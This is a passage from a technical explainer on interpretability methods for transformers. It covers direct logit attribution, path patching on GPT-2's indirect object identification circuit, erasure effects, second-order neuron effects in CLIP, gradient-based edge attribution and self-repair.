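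Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching any of the name movers (heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) sharply reduced the average logit difference, so these heads raise it in the intact model. Patching either of the negative name movers (heads 10.7 and 11.10) increased the difference, so these heads lower it.

The name movers gave an average attention weight of 0.59 to the indirect object, which suggested that they copy whichever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues tested this in two ways. Over 500 samples, they found a correlation above 0.81 between a head's attention to a name and the dot product of its output with that name's unembedding vector, which is direct logit attribution without the scale. They then took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP, passed it through the head's value and output matrices as if the head attended only there, and checked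 whether that name was among the top five logits. This happened more than 95% of the time for each of the three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The negative name movers passed the same copying test 98% of the time when the sign of their matrices was reversed, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads help the model avoid overconfident predictions, since a confident wrong prediction greatly increases the training loss. In the larger GPT-2 medium, they again found only a few heads with large direct effects, but some of these did not attend to either name.

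### Which paths count as direct

Wang and colleagues recomputed the MLPs in this search, so the "direct" effect they measured includes a head's effect on the logits through later MLPs as well as straight through the residual stream. Direct logit attribution measures a different quantity because it excludes effects through both later heads and later MLPs.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose the MLP reads what the head writes, and would write $(2, 4)$ instead of $(0, 4)$ if the head wrote nothing. We keep the length fixed at 5. If we delete the head's vector and freeze the MLP, the logit difference falls from 3 to −1, so the head's direct effect is 4. If we recompute the MLP, the final sum is $(1, 4)$ and the logit difference falls only to 1, so the direct effect is 2. Both values are correct, because we treat the MLP as a node only in the first case.

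We can treat the layer-norm scale the same way, as another quantity that every component influences. The direct effect excludes a component's influence through the scale if we freeze the scale, and includes it if we recompute the scale.

The same choice arises when the target is another component inside the model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses subcomponents of the model's weights as nodes and estimates the direct effect of one on another with gradients. An ordinary gradient measures how a small change in the first subcomponent's activation affects the second's along every path between them. The method blocks the gradient at all other subcomponents to keep only the direct paths, and then multiplies the result by the first subcomponent's activation.

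### Early components and cancelling writes

A component with a small direct effect can still be important. The S-inhibition heads, in layers 7 and 8, did not stand out in the search above, because they affect the answer by changing where the name movers attend. Direct logit attribution systematically misses such components. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the method becomes less reliable the further a component is from the unembedding, and that this explains why researchers using it have found self-repair only in late layers.

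This is partly because early components write for later components, which do not read the stream through the unembedding matrix. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) tested this on a model he trained with the GPT-2 small architecture. He compared what a middle-layer component writes with what a later component that reads it responds to. When he interpreted the writing component through the unembedding, the two descriptions were essentially uncorrelated (−0.02). When he described both components by the internal states that different tokens typically produce at the reading component's layer, the correlation was a modest 0.28, but the match beat a random control in 76% of cases.

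The terms of the sum also cancel heavily. Oskin counted each MLP neuron and each single channel of an attention head as a component, and found that the contributions against the predicted token were typically about seven times as large as the net contribution in its favour. The number of components that produced a token therefore depends on how we count them. If we ignore the signs, between 3,000 and 200,000 components make up most of the total for a single prediction. In his main model, the smallest set that reaches 90% of the net contribution has 53 components.

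An accounting rule can't determine which count is right, but Oskin also intervened on the model. At the position making the prediction, he kept a few components, set all the others to zero, and let the ones he kept recompute their outputs. Eight well-chosen components were enough to produce the same token as the full model, whereas eight random ones failed on all 115 predictions he tested. This supports the smaller count for the final position, although the eight components could still use everything the full model had computed at earlier positions.

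### Erased writes

Some of this cancellation happens because later components remove what earlier ones wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a four-layer transformer with eight heads per layer. To follow a head's output $b$ through the model, they calculated how much of it was present in a later vector $a$:

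$$PR(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}.$$

This projection ratio is 1 if all of $b$ remains and 0 if none does. On 300 samples of training text, the ratio for head 2 of layer 0 stayed near 1 until the end of layer 1, then dropped to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of those eight heads wrote in the direction opposite to the early head's output, and together they typically removed 90.7% of it.

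To check that these heads were reacting to the early head, Janiak and colleagues subtracted the early head's output only from the input to the later heads' value vectors. The ratio after layer 2 rose from 0.12 to 0.91, so most of the erasure depended on the erasing heads reading that output. The researchers suggest that the erasure serves to free space in the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than the model's components could use together.

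Erasure makes the direct effects of both the early head and the erasing heads misleading. The early head appears to promote certain tokens, and the erasing heads appear to suppress them. When Janiak and colleagues applied direct logit attribution to the model's top two predictions, the early head's contribution had a correlation of −0.70 with the part of the erasing heads' contribution that came from reading the early head's output. On average, the erasing heads removed about 61% of the early head's apparent contribution.

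They then wrote four prompts on which direct logit attribution would credit the early head with the right answer. In one, "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and the early head seems to favour "bottom" over "top". But the head's attribution hardly changed when they replaced its input with unrelated text, which gave it no reason to favour "bottom". For other heads with high attributions on these prompts, the same replacement made a large difference.

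Janiak and colleagues conclude that the early head does not directly contribute to these predictions. Two separate problems are involved, the choice of baseline and erasure. The head writes nearly the same amount in the direction of "bottom" whatever the text, so its direct effect is large when measured against a baseline of zero output, as in direct logit attribution, but close to zero when measured against its output on another prompt. Using a corrupted prompt as the baseline solves this problem. Erasure leaves the direct effect intact but adds an indirect effect of the opposite sign, so a researcher has to measure the total effect as well. Janiak and colleagues therefore recommend using activation patching alongside attribution. They studied one head in one small model, so how common such erasure is in larger models remains open.

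### Second-order effects of neurons

For some components, neither the direct effect nor the total effect is informative. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, found this in CLIP, a model that maps images and captions into a shared vector space. Its image encoder is a transformer that processes image patches plus an extra "class token", from which it takes its output. The direct effects of the MLP layers are nearly constant from image to image, so they reveal little about what any neuron does. Ablating a single neuron doesn't reveal much either, because many neurons encode the same concept and others compensate.

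They therefore measured one family of indirect paths, from a neuron through a single later attention head and then straight to the output. If neuron $n$ in layer $l$ has activation $p_i$ at patch $i$ and output vector $w$, its second-order effect is

$$\phi = \sum_{l' > l} \sum_{h} \sum_{i} \left( p_i\, a_i^{l',h} \right) \left( P\, W_{VO}^{l',h}\, w \right).$$

Here $a_i^{l',h}$ is the attention weight from the class token to patch $i$ in head $h$ of layer $l'$, $W_{VO}$ combines the head's value and output matrices, and $P$ maps the residual stream to CLIP's output space. The first bracket depends on the image, and the second depends only on the model's weights. The main text leaves out layer norm for simplicity, but the experiments include it.

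In a 12-layer version of CLIP, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced these effects with their averages over about 5,000 images, for all the neurons in a layer at once. They then measured how accurately the model classified ImageNet images. Accuracy fell most for layers 8 to 10, which come just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects. Each neuron's effect was significant for less than 2% of the images, and a single direction in the output space was enough to approximate it.

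For layer 9 they compared this with mean-ablating the neurons themselves and letting the rest of the model respond, which they call the indirect effect:

| | Accuracy after ablation | Variance along the main direction |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons' whole output | 52.3% | 11.0% |
| Second-order effect only | 29.6% | 48.2% |

Removing the neurons' second-order effects, which travel along only one family of paths, did more damage than removing the neurons' whole output. Gandelsman and colleagues attribute this to self-repair. Later components could compensate when the neurons were ablated, but not when the second-order effects were removed at the output. The larger drop therefore measures what the neurons normally supply through these paths, and overstates how much the model depends on them.

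Captions share CLIP's output space, so the researchers could describe each neuron's direction in words. One neuron's direction pointed towards both "yacht" and "cabriolet". The researchers used such overlaps to generate images designed to make CLIP confuse two classes. When they chose the words using second-order effects, an average of 22.7% of the images meant to make CLIP classify a dog as a deer succeeded, compared with 6.3% when they used ordinary ablation effects. For the other class pairs, second-order effects gave lower success rates, from 5.3% to 8.0%, but still did better than the alternatives. This is some evidence that second-order effects identify what the neurons do.

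The formula holds the attention weights fixed, so it does not capture the effect of any neuron that works by changing where later heads attend. It also leaves out paths through two heads in a row or through later MLPs. The second-order effect counts as indirect here because it passes through heads, which are nodes.

### Attribution that includes indirect routes

Several recent methods extend direct logit attribution to longer routes without running the model again for each component. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) starts from the target token's unembedding vector, the direction a component has to write in to raise that token's logit directly. Moving back through the layers, the method adds the directions that would raise the logit through each layer's heads and neurons, using a linear approximation of how these respond. A component's score is the dot product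 of its output with the accumulated vector, so it includes both direct and indirect effects.

The method is much faster than activation patching on long texts. On a set of reading-comprehension questions, it took 129 seconds, compared with 5,371 for activation patching. To check its accuracy, Jantsch and colleagues used both methods to score all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the IOI task. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.80, and the lists of the 20 most important heads overlapped by 70%. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, which they attribute to noise among about 900 heads that have almost no effect.

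The results on ablation tests are more mixed. When Jantsch and colleagues ranked heads and neurons by their scores, then removed or restored the top-ranked ones, the method clearly beat the alternatives on factual recall. On IOI, ranking the heads by the size of their activations did better, with a total score of 92.9 against 86.9. The linear approximation also does not capture effects that components have only in combination. Jantsch and colleagues add that their method misses suppressive components such as the negative name movers, because it attributes a single token's logit and leaves out the final softmax.

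*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) starts from direct logit attribution and passes each component's credit back to the earlier components that supplied its input. It keeps attention weights and neuron activations fixed at their values from the run, and divides a head's credit equally between its queries, keys and values. On 100 IOI prompts, the method recovered the links between groups of heads that Wang and colleagues had found by intervention. For example, the S-inhibition heads were usually the strongest input to the name movers' queries.

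However, components in layer 0 received a lot of credit on every prompt, whether or not it involved the task. As with the early head in GELU-4L, Chen and colleagues needed other prompts to show that these large contributions had little to do with the task. When they reran the method on prompts with three unrelated names, the known IOI components in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the traced inputs 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while the layer-0 components appeared almost as often as before. Chen and colleagues compare the layer-0 components to a bias term, a constant that the model adds whatever the input.

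## Path patching and effects along chosen paths

Chen and colleagues checked their credit tracing against links that Wang and colleagues had already found by path patching. The search for the name movers was the simplest use of that method, because the path ended at the logits. Path patching can also measure how one head affects another through each of the second head's inputs. It can therefore find components such as the S-inhibition heads, which affect the answer mainly through later heads.

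### From a sender to a receiver

A path patching experiment has a sender, the head whose output we change, and a receiver, the part of the model that reads the change. Suppose the sender is S-inhibition head 7.9 and the receiver is the query of name mover 9.9 at END. The algorithm that Wang and colleagues give then has five steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and on the corrupted prompt, and store the activations from both runs.
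2. Start a third run, on the clean prompt. Replace the sender's output with its corrupted value, and freeze every other head at its clean output.
3. Let the MLPs and layer norms in this run respond to the change.
4. Store the query that head 9.9 would compute from the altered residual stream. Head 9.9 is itself frozen in this run, so its new query doesn't affect anything yet.
5. Run the model on the clean prompt a fourth time. Replace only head 9.9's query with the stored one, and let everything after it respond.

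The effect of the path is the change in logit difference from the ordinary clean run to the fourth run. Wang and colleagues averaged this effect over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

Using the third run alone would just repeat the search for the name movers, because its logits reflect only the sender's direct effect. In the fourth run, the sender's output is clean again, and the change enters the model only at head 9.9's query.

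Freezing the other heads excludes any route from the sender to the receiver that passes through a third head. Routes through MLPs still count, because the MLPs are not nodes here. Every route after the receiver also counts. The name mover's altered output reaches the logits directly, but it also feeds into later heads and may change their outputs. The result is therefore the combined effect of all paths that begin with the same step from sender to receiver.

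With several receivers, the algorithm computes each altered input separately and inserts them all in the last run. This blocks some routes between the receivers. For example, name mover 9.9 could normally influence the query of name mover 10.0, but not if the experiment overwrites that query.

### Tracing the circuit backwards

The receiver can be a head's query, key or value. Patching the path to the query or key shows which earlier heads affect where the receiving head attends, while patching the path to the value shows which ones affect what it copies.

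Wang and colleagues started with the queries of the name movers. They had already found that these heads copy whichever name they attend to, so they did not study the values further. They also expected the keys at the indirect object to contain little information about the task, because that name comes early in the prompt. They relied on this reasoning instead of measuring effects through the keys and values, so their search could have missed a head that acts on the name movers through either one.

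Four heads stood out: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Patching any of them along the path to the name movers' queries significantly lowered the logit difference. When Wang and colleagues patched all four together, the name movers attended more to S1 and less to the indirect object, which is why they named the four S-inhibition heads. They then made the heads they had found into receivers and repeated the search:

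| Receiver | Position of the senders | Heads that support the right answer through this path |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers' queries | END | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| S-inhibition heads' values | S2 | 0.1, 3.0, 5.5, 6.9 |
| S-inhibition heads' keys | S2 | 0.10, 5.8, 5.9 |
| S-inhibition heads' queries | END | None with a significant effect |
| Induction heads' keys | The token after S1 | 2.2, 4.11 |
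| Induction heads' queries | S2 | None with a significant effect |

The keys and values of the same receivers gave different lists of heads. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 supported the right answer through the values of the S-inhibition heads but worked against it through their keys. Patching these heads everywhere at once would have mixed the two effects.

The trace shows which heads affect which, but not what information passes between them. The S-inhibition heads give S2 an average attention weight of 0.51, so much of what they write at END comes from S2. Wang and colleagues suspected that this output contained two signals, one for the repeated name and one for the position where it first occurred. To separate the signals, they replaced the outputs of all four heads with outputs from altered prompts. Some of these prompts repeated the other name or an unrelated one, and some exchanged the positions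 of the first two names. The table gives the model's logit difference after each replacement.

| | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original name signal | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name signal | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted name signal | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these results well:

$$LD \approx 2.31\, s_{pos} + 0.99\, s_{tok},$$

where $s_{pos}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and $s_{tok}$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. The mean error is 7% of the original logit difference. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. With both signals inverted, the model prefers the wrong name almost as strongly as it originally preferred the right one.

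The position signal seems to be relative. When Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with those from prompts that had a longer opening but the same distance between S1 and S2, the logit difference stayed almost the same (3.57, compared with 3.56).

This experiment used ordinary activation patching because some name movers depend on other name movers and path patching would have cut those links. The results therefore measure the total effects of the S-inhibition heads.

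Wang and colleagues used the same method to test whether the position signal originates in the duplicate token and induction heads. Changing the position signal in those heads' outputs produced at least 88% of the drop in logit difference that patching the S-inhibition heads produced. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect. So these heads supply the position of the repeated name, but the name itself must reach the S-inhibition heads by some other route.

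### Giving each path its own input

The sender-to-receiver algorithm chooses one step of a path. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended it to any set of complete paths from input to output. The difficulty is that paths share nodes. Consider a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that each read the residual stream and add to it:

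$$G(x) = f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x.$$

Both $f_1$ and the output read what $f_0$ writes. To change only what $f_1$ receives from $f_0$, we need two copies of $f_0$. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues copy every node that has several readers until each copy has only one, and then number the copies of the input:

$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.$$

If all four inputs are the same, this is the original network, but each input now belongs to exactly one path. $x_0$ goes straight to the output, $x_1$ goes through $f_0$, $x_2$ goes through $f_1$, and $x_3$ goes through both. Replacing $x_3$ with the corrupted input therefore changes only the path through both layers.

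A hypothesis in this framework is a list of the paths that matter, called $P$ here. To test it, we give the clean input $a$ to the paths in $P$ and the corrupted input $a'$ to all the others. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be the same as in the clean run. Let $Y_P(a, a')$ be the output of this mixed run and $\delta$ a measure of how much two outputs differ. The average unexplained effect is the mean difference over many pairs of inputs:

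$$AUE(P) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\delta\big(Y(a),\, Y_P(a, a')\big)\big].$$

Dividing by the effect of corrupting every path gives the proportion explained:

$$1 - \frac{AUE(P)}{\mathbb{E}\big[\,\delta\big(Y(a),\, Y(a')\big)\big]}.$$

This percentage is 100% if the chosen paths reproduce the clean output on every pair, and 0% if the hypothesis does no better than the claim that no path matters. It can be negative, because the output of a partly corrupted run can be further from the clean output than that of a fully corrupted run.

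In the small network from earlier, with $A = 2x$, $B = A \cdot x$ and $Y = A + B + x$, copying gives

$$Y_T = x_0 + 2x_1 + 2x_3 x_2.$$

The clean input is 1 and the corrupted input is 0. Suppose the hypothesis is that only the two paths that avoid $B$ matter. Then $x_0$ and $x_1$ take the clean value 1, $x_2$ and $x_3$ take the corrupted value 0, and the output is 3 instead of 5. The hypothesis therefore explains 3 of the total effect of 5, or 60%. Adding just one of the paths through $B$ does not improve this, because $B$ multiplies its two inputs and one of them would still be 0. Adding both paths raises it to 100%.

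The mixed run is a deterministic version of Pearl's path-specific effect, which is the effect of changing a cause along selected paths while all other paths carry its reference value. Here the clean input is the reference, and the selected paths are the ones outside $P$. A hypothesis is therefore true if the path-specific effect along all the paths it leaves out is zero. The effect of the input through a component, defined earlier, is also a path-specific effect, where the selected paths are all those through the component.

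### Path-specific effects that no trial can identify

In medicine, some path-specific effects cannot be determined from any data. In the example of the smokers who quit, suppose that high blood pressure also damages the kidneys, and that kidney damage makes heart attacks more likely. Quitting can then affect heart attacks in four ways: directly, through blood pressure alone, through blood pressure and then the kidneys, and through the kidneys alone. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (Le, Tu and colleagues, 2026) studies causal graphs of this shape.

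The problem is to separate the two paths that involve blood pressure. We would need to know a person's risk if his heart were exposed to the blood pressure of a quitter while his kidneys developed under the blood pressure of a smoker. Let $Z$ be blood pressure and $M$ kidney damage, let $a$ stand for smoking and let $a^*$ stand for quitting. If he has quit, the outcome we need is

$$Y\big(a^*,\, Z(a^*),\, M(a, Z(a))\big).$$

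Blood pressure appears in it twice, with two different values. Statisticians call such a variable a recanting witness. Under the standard assumptions, data can identify the direct effect, the effect through the kidneys alone, and the combined effect of the two blood-pressure paths, but generally not how that combined effect divides between those two paths.

Networks don't have this difficulty, because we can send different values of the same component to different readers. Researchers therefore routinely compute quantities for transformers that no clinical trial could identify. We already sent two different values of $A$ when we measured its direct effect in the small network, where the final sum received 0 from $A$ but $B$ still read 2. $A$ was a recanting witness in that calculation, and so is any attention head when we measure its direct effect while later components keep responding to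 its clean output.

Even a crossover trial, which would measure a patient's blood pressure under each treatment, would not let us expose his heart to one pressure and his kidneys to the other.

Medical statisticians can use a substitute called a recanting twin. In one of the two places where the variable appears, they replace the person's own value with a random draw from the values of similar people. These substitute effects are identifiable, and they equal the natural ones when the outcome is linear and the two mediators do not interact. Le and colleagues ran nonlinear simulations across four scenarios with 320 settings in total. The substitute and natural effects had opposite signs in 5% to 43% of cases and ranked the paths differently in 15% to 56%. The disagreement depended strongly on the correlation between a person's two possible values of the variable. Nobody can observe this correlation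 in people, but in a network we can record both values for every prompt.

A path's effect can depend on which other paths are already corrupted, so even an exactly computed path-specific effect is not the only reasonable measure of the path's importance. In the small network, corrupting the path through $A$ to $B$ first lowers the output from 5 to 3, and then corrupting the path straight to $B$ changes nothing. If we reverse the order, corrupting the path straight to $B$ lowers the output by 2, and corrupting the path through $A$ has no further effect.

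### A test of the standard account of induction heads

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used their method to test a well-known explanation of induction heads. After the single token "N", GPT-2 predicts common continuations such as "athan" or "ancy". After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", it assigns a much higher probability to "athan". According to the explanation, a previous token head in an early layer records at the "athan" position that the previous token was "N". A later induction head, at the second "N", has a query that matches this information, so it attends to "athan" and copies it to the output.

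The model in their experiment had two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. They used attention patterns to identify head 0.0 as a previous token head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads. They ran the model on the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 web texts held out from training, and for the corrupted input they drew another text at random from the same set. They measured the absolute change in the model's loss at each token, where the loss depends on the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Corrupting all paths through the two induction heads changed the loss by 0.702 on average, which they used as the zero point of the scale.

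They turned the standard explanation into three claims about what the induction heads read:

- The value at "athan" depends only on the token at that position, which it reads straight from the embedding.
- The query at the second "N" likewise depends only on the token at its own position.
- The key at "athan" depends only on what head 0.0 writes there.

Each claim restricts one of the three inputs, so Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested them separately and then together. The first row of the table shows the proportion explained.

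| Version | Value | Query | Key | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 64.1% | 48.7% | 53.3% | 28.2% |
| Positional | 86.2% | 72.6% | 55.8% | 48.6% |

Together, the three claims explained only 28.2% of what the two heads do to the loss on ordinary text.

Several heads in the first layer attend partly to their own position, so they write a transformed copy of the current token into the stream. The induction heads could read the token from these copies as well as from the embedding. For the second row, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore added the paths from the current token through each first-layer head to the value and the query. This raised both scores by more than 20 percentage points. The change mostly affects the description of how the token reaches the induction heads, rather than the algorithm, because the heads still use the same token as before.

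The key improved much less. Its new version included all eight first-layer heads but only the token immediately before "athan", so the smaller gain suggested that earlier tokens also matter. Head 0.6, for example, attends to several recent tokens. Such a head lets the model match a sequence of tokens instead of a single one, so when a phrase repeats, the model predicts what followed it the first time. Adding paths from a three-token window to both the query and the key raised the proportion explained from 52.5% to 59.5% for those two inputs, and from 48.6% to 55.2% for all three.

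To see what was missing, the researchers looked at individual tokens where the restricted model's loss differed most from the original's. Many were names that had occurred before. The researchers proposed that head 1.5 also "parrots", meaning it makes any earlier token more likely to appear again, in proportion to how often such tokens tend to repeat. The three-token hypothesis fit true induction better than it fit parroting. It left 0.219 of an average effect of 0.907 (about 24%) unexplained where induction helps, compared with 0.777 of 1.444 (about 54%) where an uncommon token had merely occurred before. Adding the paths that parroting requires raised the proportion explained on the full dataset to 73.5%.

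So the standard account correctly describes part of what these heads do in this model, but less than half. The refinements that raised the score from 28.2% to 73.5% each added paths to the hypothesis. A hypothesis that every path matters would score 100% by definition, so a higher score is informative only if the list of paths stays short.

### How the tests can mislead

The choice of corrupted input affects path patching as much as any other kind of patching. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 short prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", which it usually completes with another number. Across their prompts, the model gave numbers a total probability of 88.1%. They then replaced the activations of single heads with activations from a prompt in which either random noise blurred the number or a different number took its place. Activations from the noised prompt lowered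 the probability of a numerical completion to 82.5% for head 5.6 and 83.9% for head 6.1. With a different number, the probabilities were 88.0% and 88.3%, respectively. The researchers suspect that these two heads help detect that the token is a number, which remains true when one number replaces another. Whether the heads matter therefore depends on whether the question is why the model predicts any number or why it predicts a particular one.

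The choice of average matters too. Suppose corrupting a set of paths raises the loss by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half. The average loss is unchanged, although the paths affect every prompt. The average unexplained effect avoids this problem by averaging the absolute differences. Wang and colleagues instead compared their IOI circuit's average logit difference with the full model's and found a gap of 0.46, or 13%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that such a gap could understate the circuit's error, because errors in opposite directions on different prompts cancel.

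Researchers sometimes want this cancellation. In prompts that ask which of two animals is bigger, some components may favour an animal only because its name is common. If half the prompts instead ask which is smaller, the preference for common names cancels in the average, and only components that respond to the question still show an effect.

Effects can also cancel within a single prompt. If $f_0$ writes approximately $-x$, it erases the input from the stream, much as later heads erased the early head's output in GELU-4L. Corrupting only the direct path to the output or only the path through $f_0$ then has a large effect, but corrupting both with the same input has almost none. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues regard this as the right result and always use the same corrupted input for all paths outside a hypothesis. But the two paths may cancel only on the texts in the dataset, so a hypothesis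 that leaves them out may fail on other texts.

A high score shows that the chosen paths are sufficient on these data, but not that they include everything the model uses. If the output is the majority vote of five identical components, any three of them score 100%, even though the model uses all five.

### Gradient estimates for edges

Both methods take a lot of compute in large models, so researchers often work with single edges of the graph. An edge is an arrow from one component to another. Patching an edge changes what the first component passes to the second and lets everything after that respond. ACDC, an automated search method from 2023, starts at the output and works backwards to decide which edges to keep. It needs a separate run of the model for every edge, which can be very slow, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) explains.

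Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate all the effects at once with gradients. If an edge carries $e(a)$ in the clean run and $e(a')$ in the corrupted run, the change in output from corrupting the edge is approximately

$$\big(e(a') - e(a)\big)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial Y}{\partial e}\bigg|_{e = e(a)}.$$

The first factor depends only on the component that writes, and the second only on how the output responds to the component that reads. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to compute both factors for the whole model, and each edge then requires one dot product.

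The estimates can be poor. On a small model that completes documentation for Python functions, Syed and colleagues compared them with the exact effects of patching each edge. The estimates accounted for only 27% of the variance in the exact effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and were typically about twice as large. The method still recovered previously published circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. Inaccurate estimates can suffice for this, since recovering a circuit only requires ranking its edges above the rest. The test is also limited, because people found the published circuits by hand and those circuits may be incomplete.

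AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes two common reasons why gradient-based estimates miss components, one of which is saturated attention. Suppose a head attends to two positions, and the clean prompt gives the first a score 6 points above the second. The softmax then gives the first position an attention weight of 0.998. If the corrupted prompt changes the difference in scores to −2, the weight falls to 0.119, a change of −0.88. But the softmax is almost flat at 6, so the gradient there predicts a change of only −0.02 and misses about 98% of the effect. AtP* fixes this by recalculating the softmax exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the model.

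The other cause is cancellation between direct and indirect effects of opposite sign. Suppose a neuron's direct effect is 10 and its indirect effect is −9, so the total is 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.1. Kramár and colleagues examined the three neurons in a 12-billion-parameter model that the gradient estimate had most underrated. The direct effects of two of them were 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, compared with a median of 0.77 for neurons that had any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so cancellation can't explain that case.

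To find such neurons, they repeat the estimate, each time setting the gradient through a different layer to zero, so that the opposing effects don't cancel in every estimate. They consider this less necessary for edges, because the opposing effects already appear on separate edges. Saturation is still a problem, including for edges that lead into MLPs.

The method can fail completely with some output measures. Researchers often use the KL divergence to measure how far the patched model's predictions are from the clean model's. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so it is at its minimum in the clean run. Its gradient there is zero, which makes the estimate for every edge zero. Syed and colleagues instead used task-specific measures such as the logit difference.

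Another improvement is to average the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted activations, a technique called integrated gradients. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes it as a way to make the circuits found by edge attribution more faithful to the model. In the saturated attention example, the average slope between 6 and −2 predicts the change correctly because some of the points lie where the softmax is steep.

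### Isolating a single path

Neither edge patching nor the sender-to-receiver algorithm measures one complete path. In the small network, patching the edge from the input to $A$ lowers the output by 4, because it changes both what $A$ adds to the output and what $B$ reads. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, separate such routes by following a change along one path at a time. If the first component on a path writes something different by $\Delta_1$, and the next component $f_2$ normally reads $x_2$, the change that it passes on is

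$$\Delta_2 = f_2(x_2 + \Delta_1) - f_2(x_2).$$

The calculation continues this way to the end of the path, and only the last change enters the final residual stream. On the path through $A$ and then $B$, $A$ changes by −2, so $B$ changes by $0 \cdot 1 - 2 \cdot 1 = -2$, and the output falls by 2. Only the components on the path have to run again.

This gives the same answer as copying the graph and corrupting one input, so the measurement was not new. Brunello and colleagues contributed a way to search for important paths, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had mostly chosen by hand. The search is difficult because the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. In GPT-2 small, a path can go through any one of 12 heads in each layer or skip them, and then go through the MLP or skip it. That gives 26 options per layer and $26^{12}$ paths, or roughly $10^{17}$, even without separating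 token positions or queries, keys and values.

The search therefore starts at the output and extends a partial path backwards only if its effect exceeds a threshold. This assumes that no complete path can contribute more than the partial path it extends. The assumption can fail when a component receives two large contributions that cancel, and the search would then discard both.

On the IOI task, the search found 97.5% of the heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, but only 47.6% of its edges. Brunello and colleagues also tested the method on a public benchmark that measures how far a circuit's behaviour is from the full model's, so lower scores are better.

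| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Qwen-2.5, multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Gradient estimate for edges | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Isolated paths | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Isolating paths worked as well as any other method on GPT-2 small, but on Qwen-2.5, which has more layers, it was not far above random. Exact edge patching also did worse on Qwen-2.5 than the gradient estimates that approximate it. This may be because the benchmark tests many edges together, and edges chosen by their exact individual effects do not necessarily work well in combination. Brunello and colleagues suspect that their own method found too few edges. A lower threshold would find more, but the computation needed rises exponentially as the threshold falls,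 and they consider the current version unsuitable for much larger models.

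## When later components make up for an ablation

When a component's direct and indirect effects have opposite signs, they can mislead a researcher even if every measurement is exact. If the two effects cancel completely, ablating the component leaves the output unchanged, even though the component directly and strongly promotes the answer.

A small network shows how this can happen. On the clean input $A = 2$, and the later component makes up whatever $A$ falls short of 2:

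$$B = 2 - A, \qquad Y = A + B.$$

In the clean run, $B$ is 0 and the output is 2. To measure the direct effect of removing $A$, we replace $A$ with 0 in the final sum and keep $B$ at 0. The output falls from 2 to 0, so the direct effect is 2. To measure the indirect effect, we keep $A$ at 2 in the final sum but recompute $B$ as if $A$ were 0. $B$ becomes 2 and the output rises to 4, so the indirect effect is −2. An ordinary ablation makes both changes at once, so $A$ contributes 0 and $B$ contributes 2. The output is still 2, and the total effect is 0.

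Researchers call this kind of response self-repair, but other mechanisms can produce the same direct and total effects. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) describes a backup that switches on fully whenever $A$ departs from its usual value, and an eraser that always cancels what $A$ writes. The table shows the output, $A + B$, for each.

| Later component | $A = 2$ (clean) | $A = 1$ | $A = 0$ (ablated) |
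|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional backup, $B = 2 - A$ | 2 + 0 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Switch, $B = 0$ if $A = 2$, otherwise 2 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Eraser, $B = -A$ | 2 − 2 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

Removing $A$ has a direct effect of 2 and a total effect of 0 in every row. But with the eraser, there is no loss to make up for, because the eraser removes $A$'s contribution from the output even in the clean run. The proportional backup and the switch differ only when $A$ is 1, so an experiment that only deletes $A$ can't distinguish them.

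### The discovery of the backup name movers

Wang and colleagues found self-repair while checking their circuit for the IOI task. Ablating all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, though it should have ruined the model's performance because these components write the answer.

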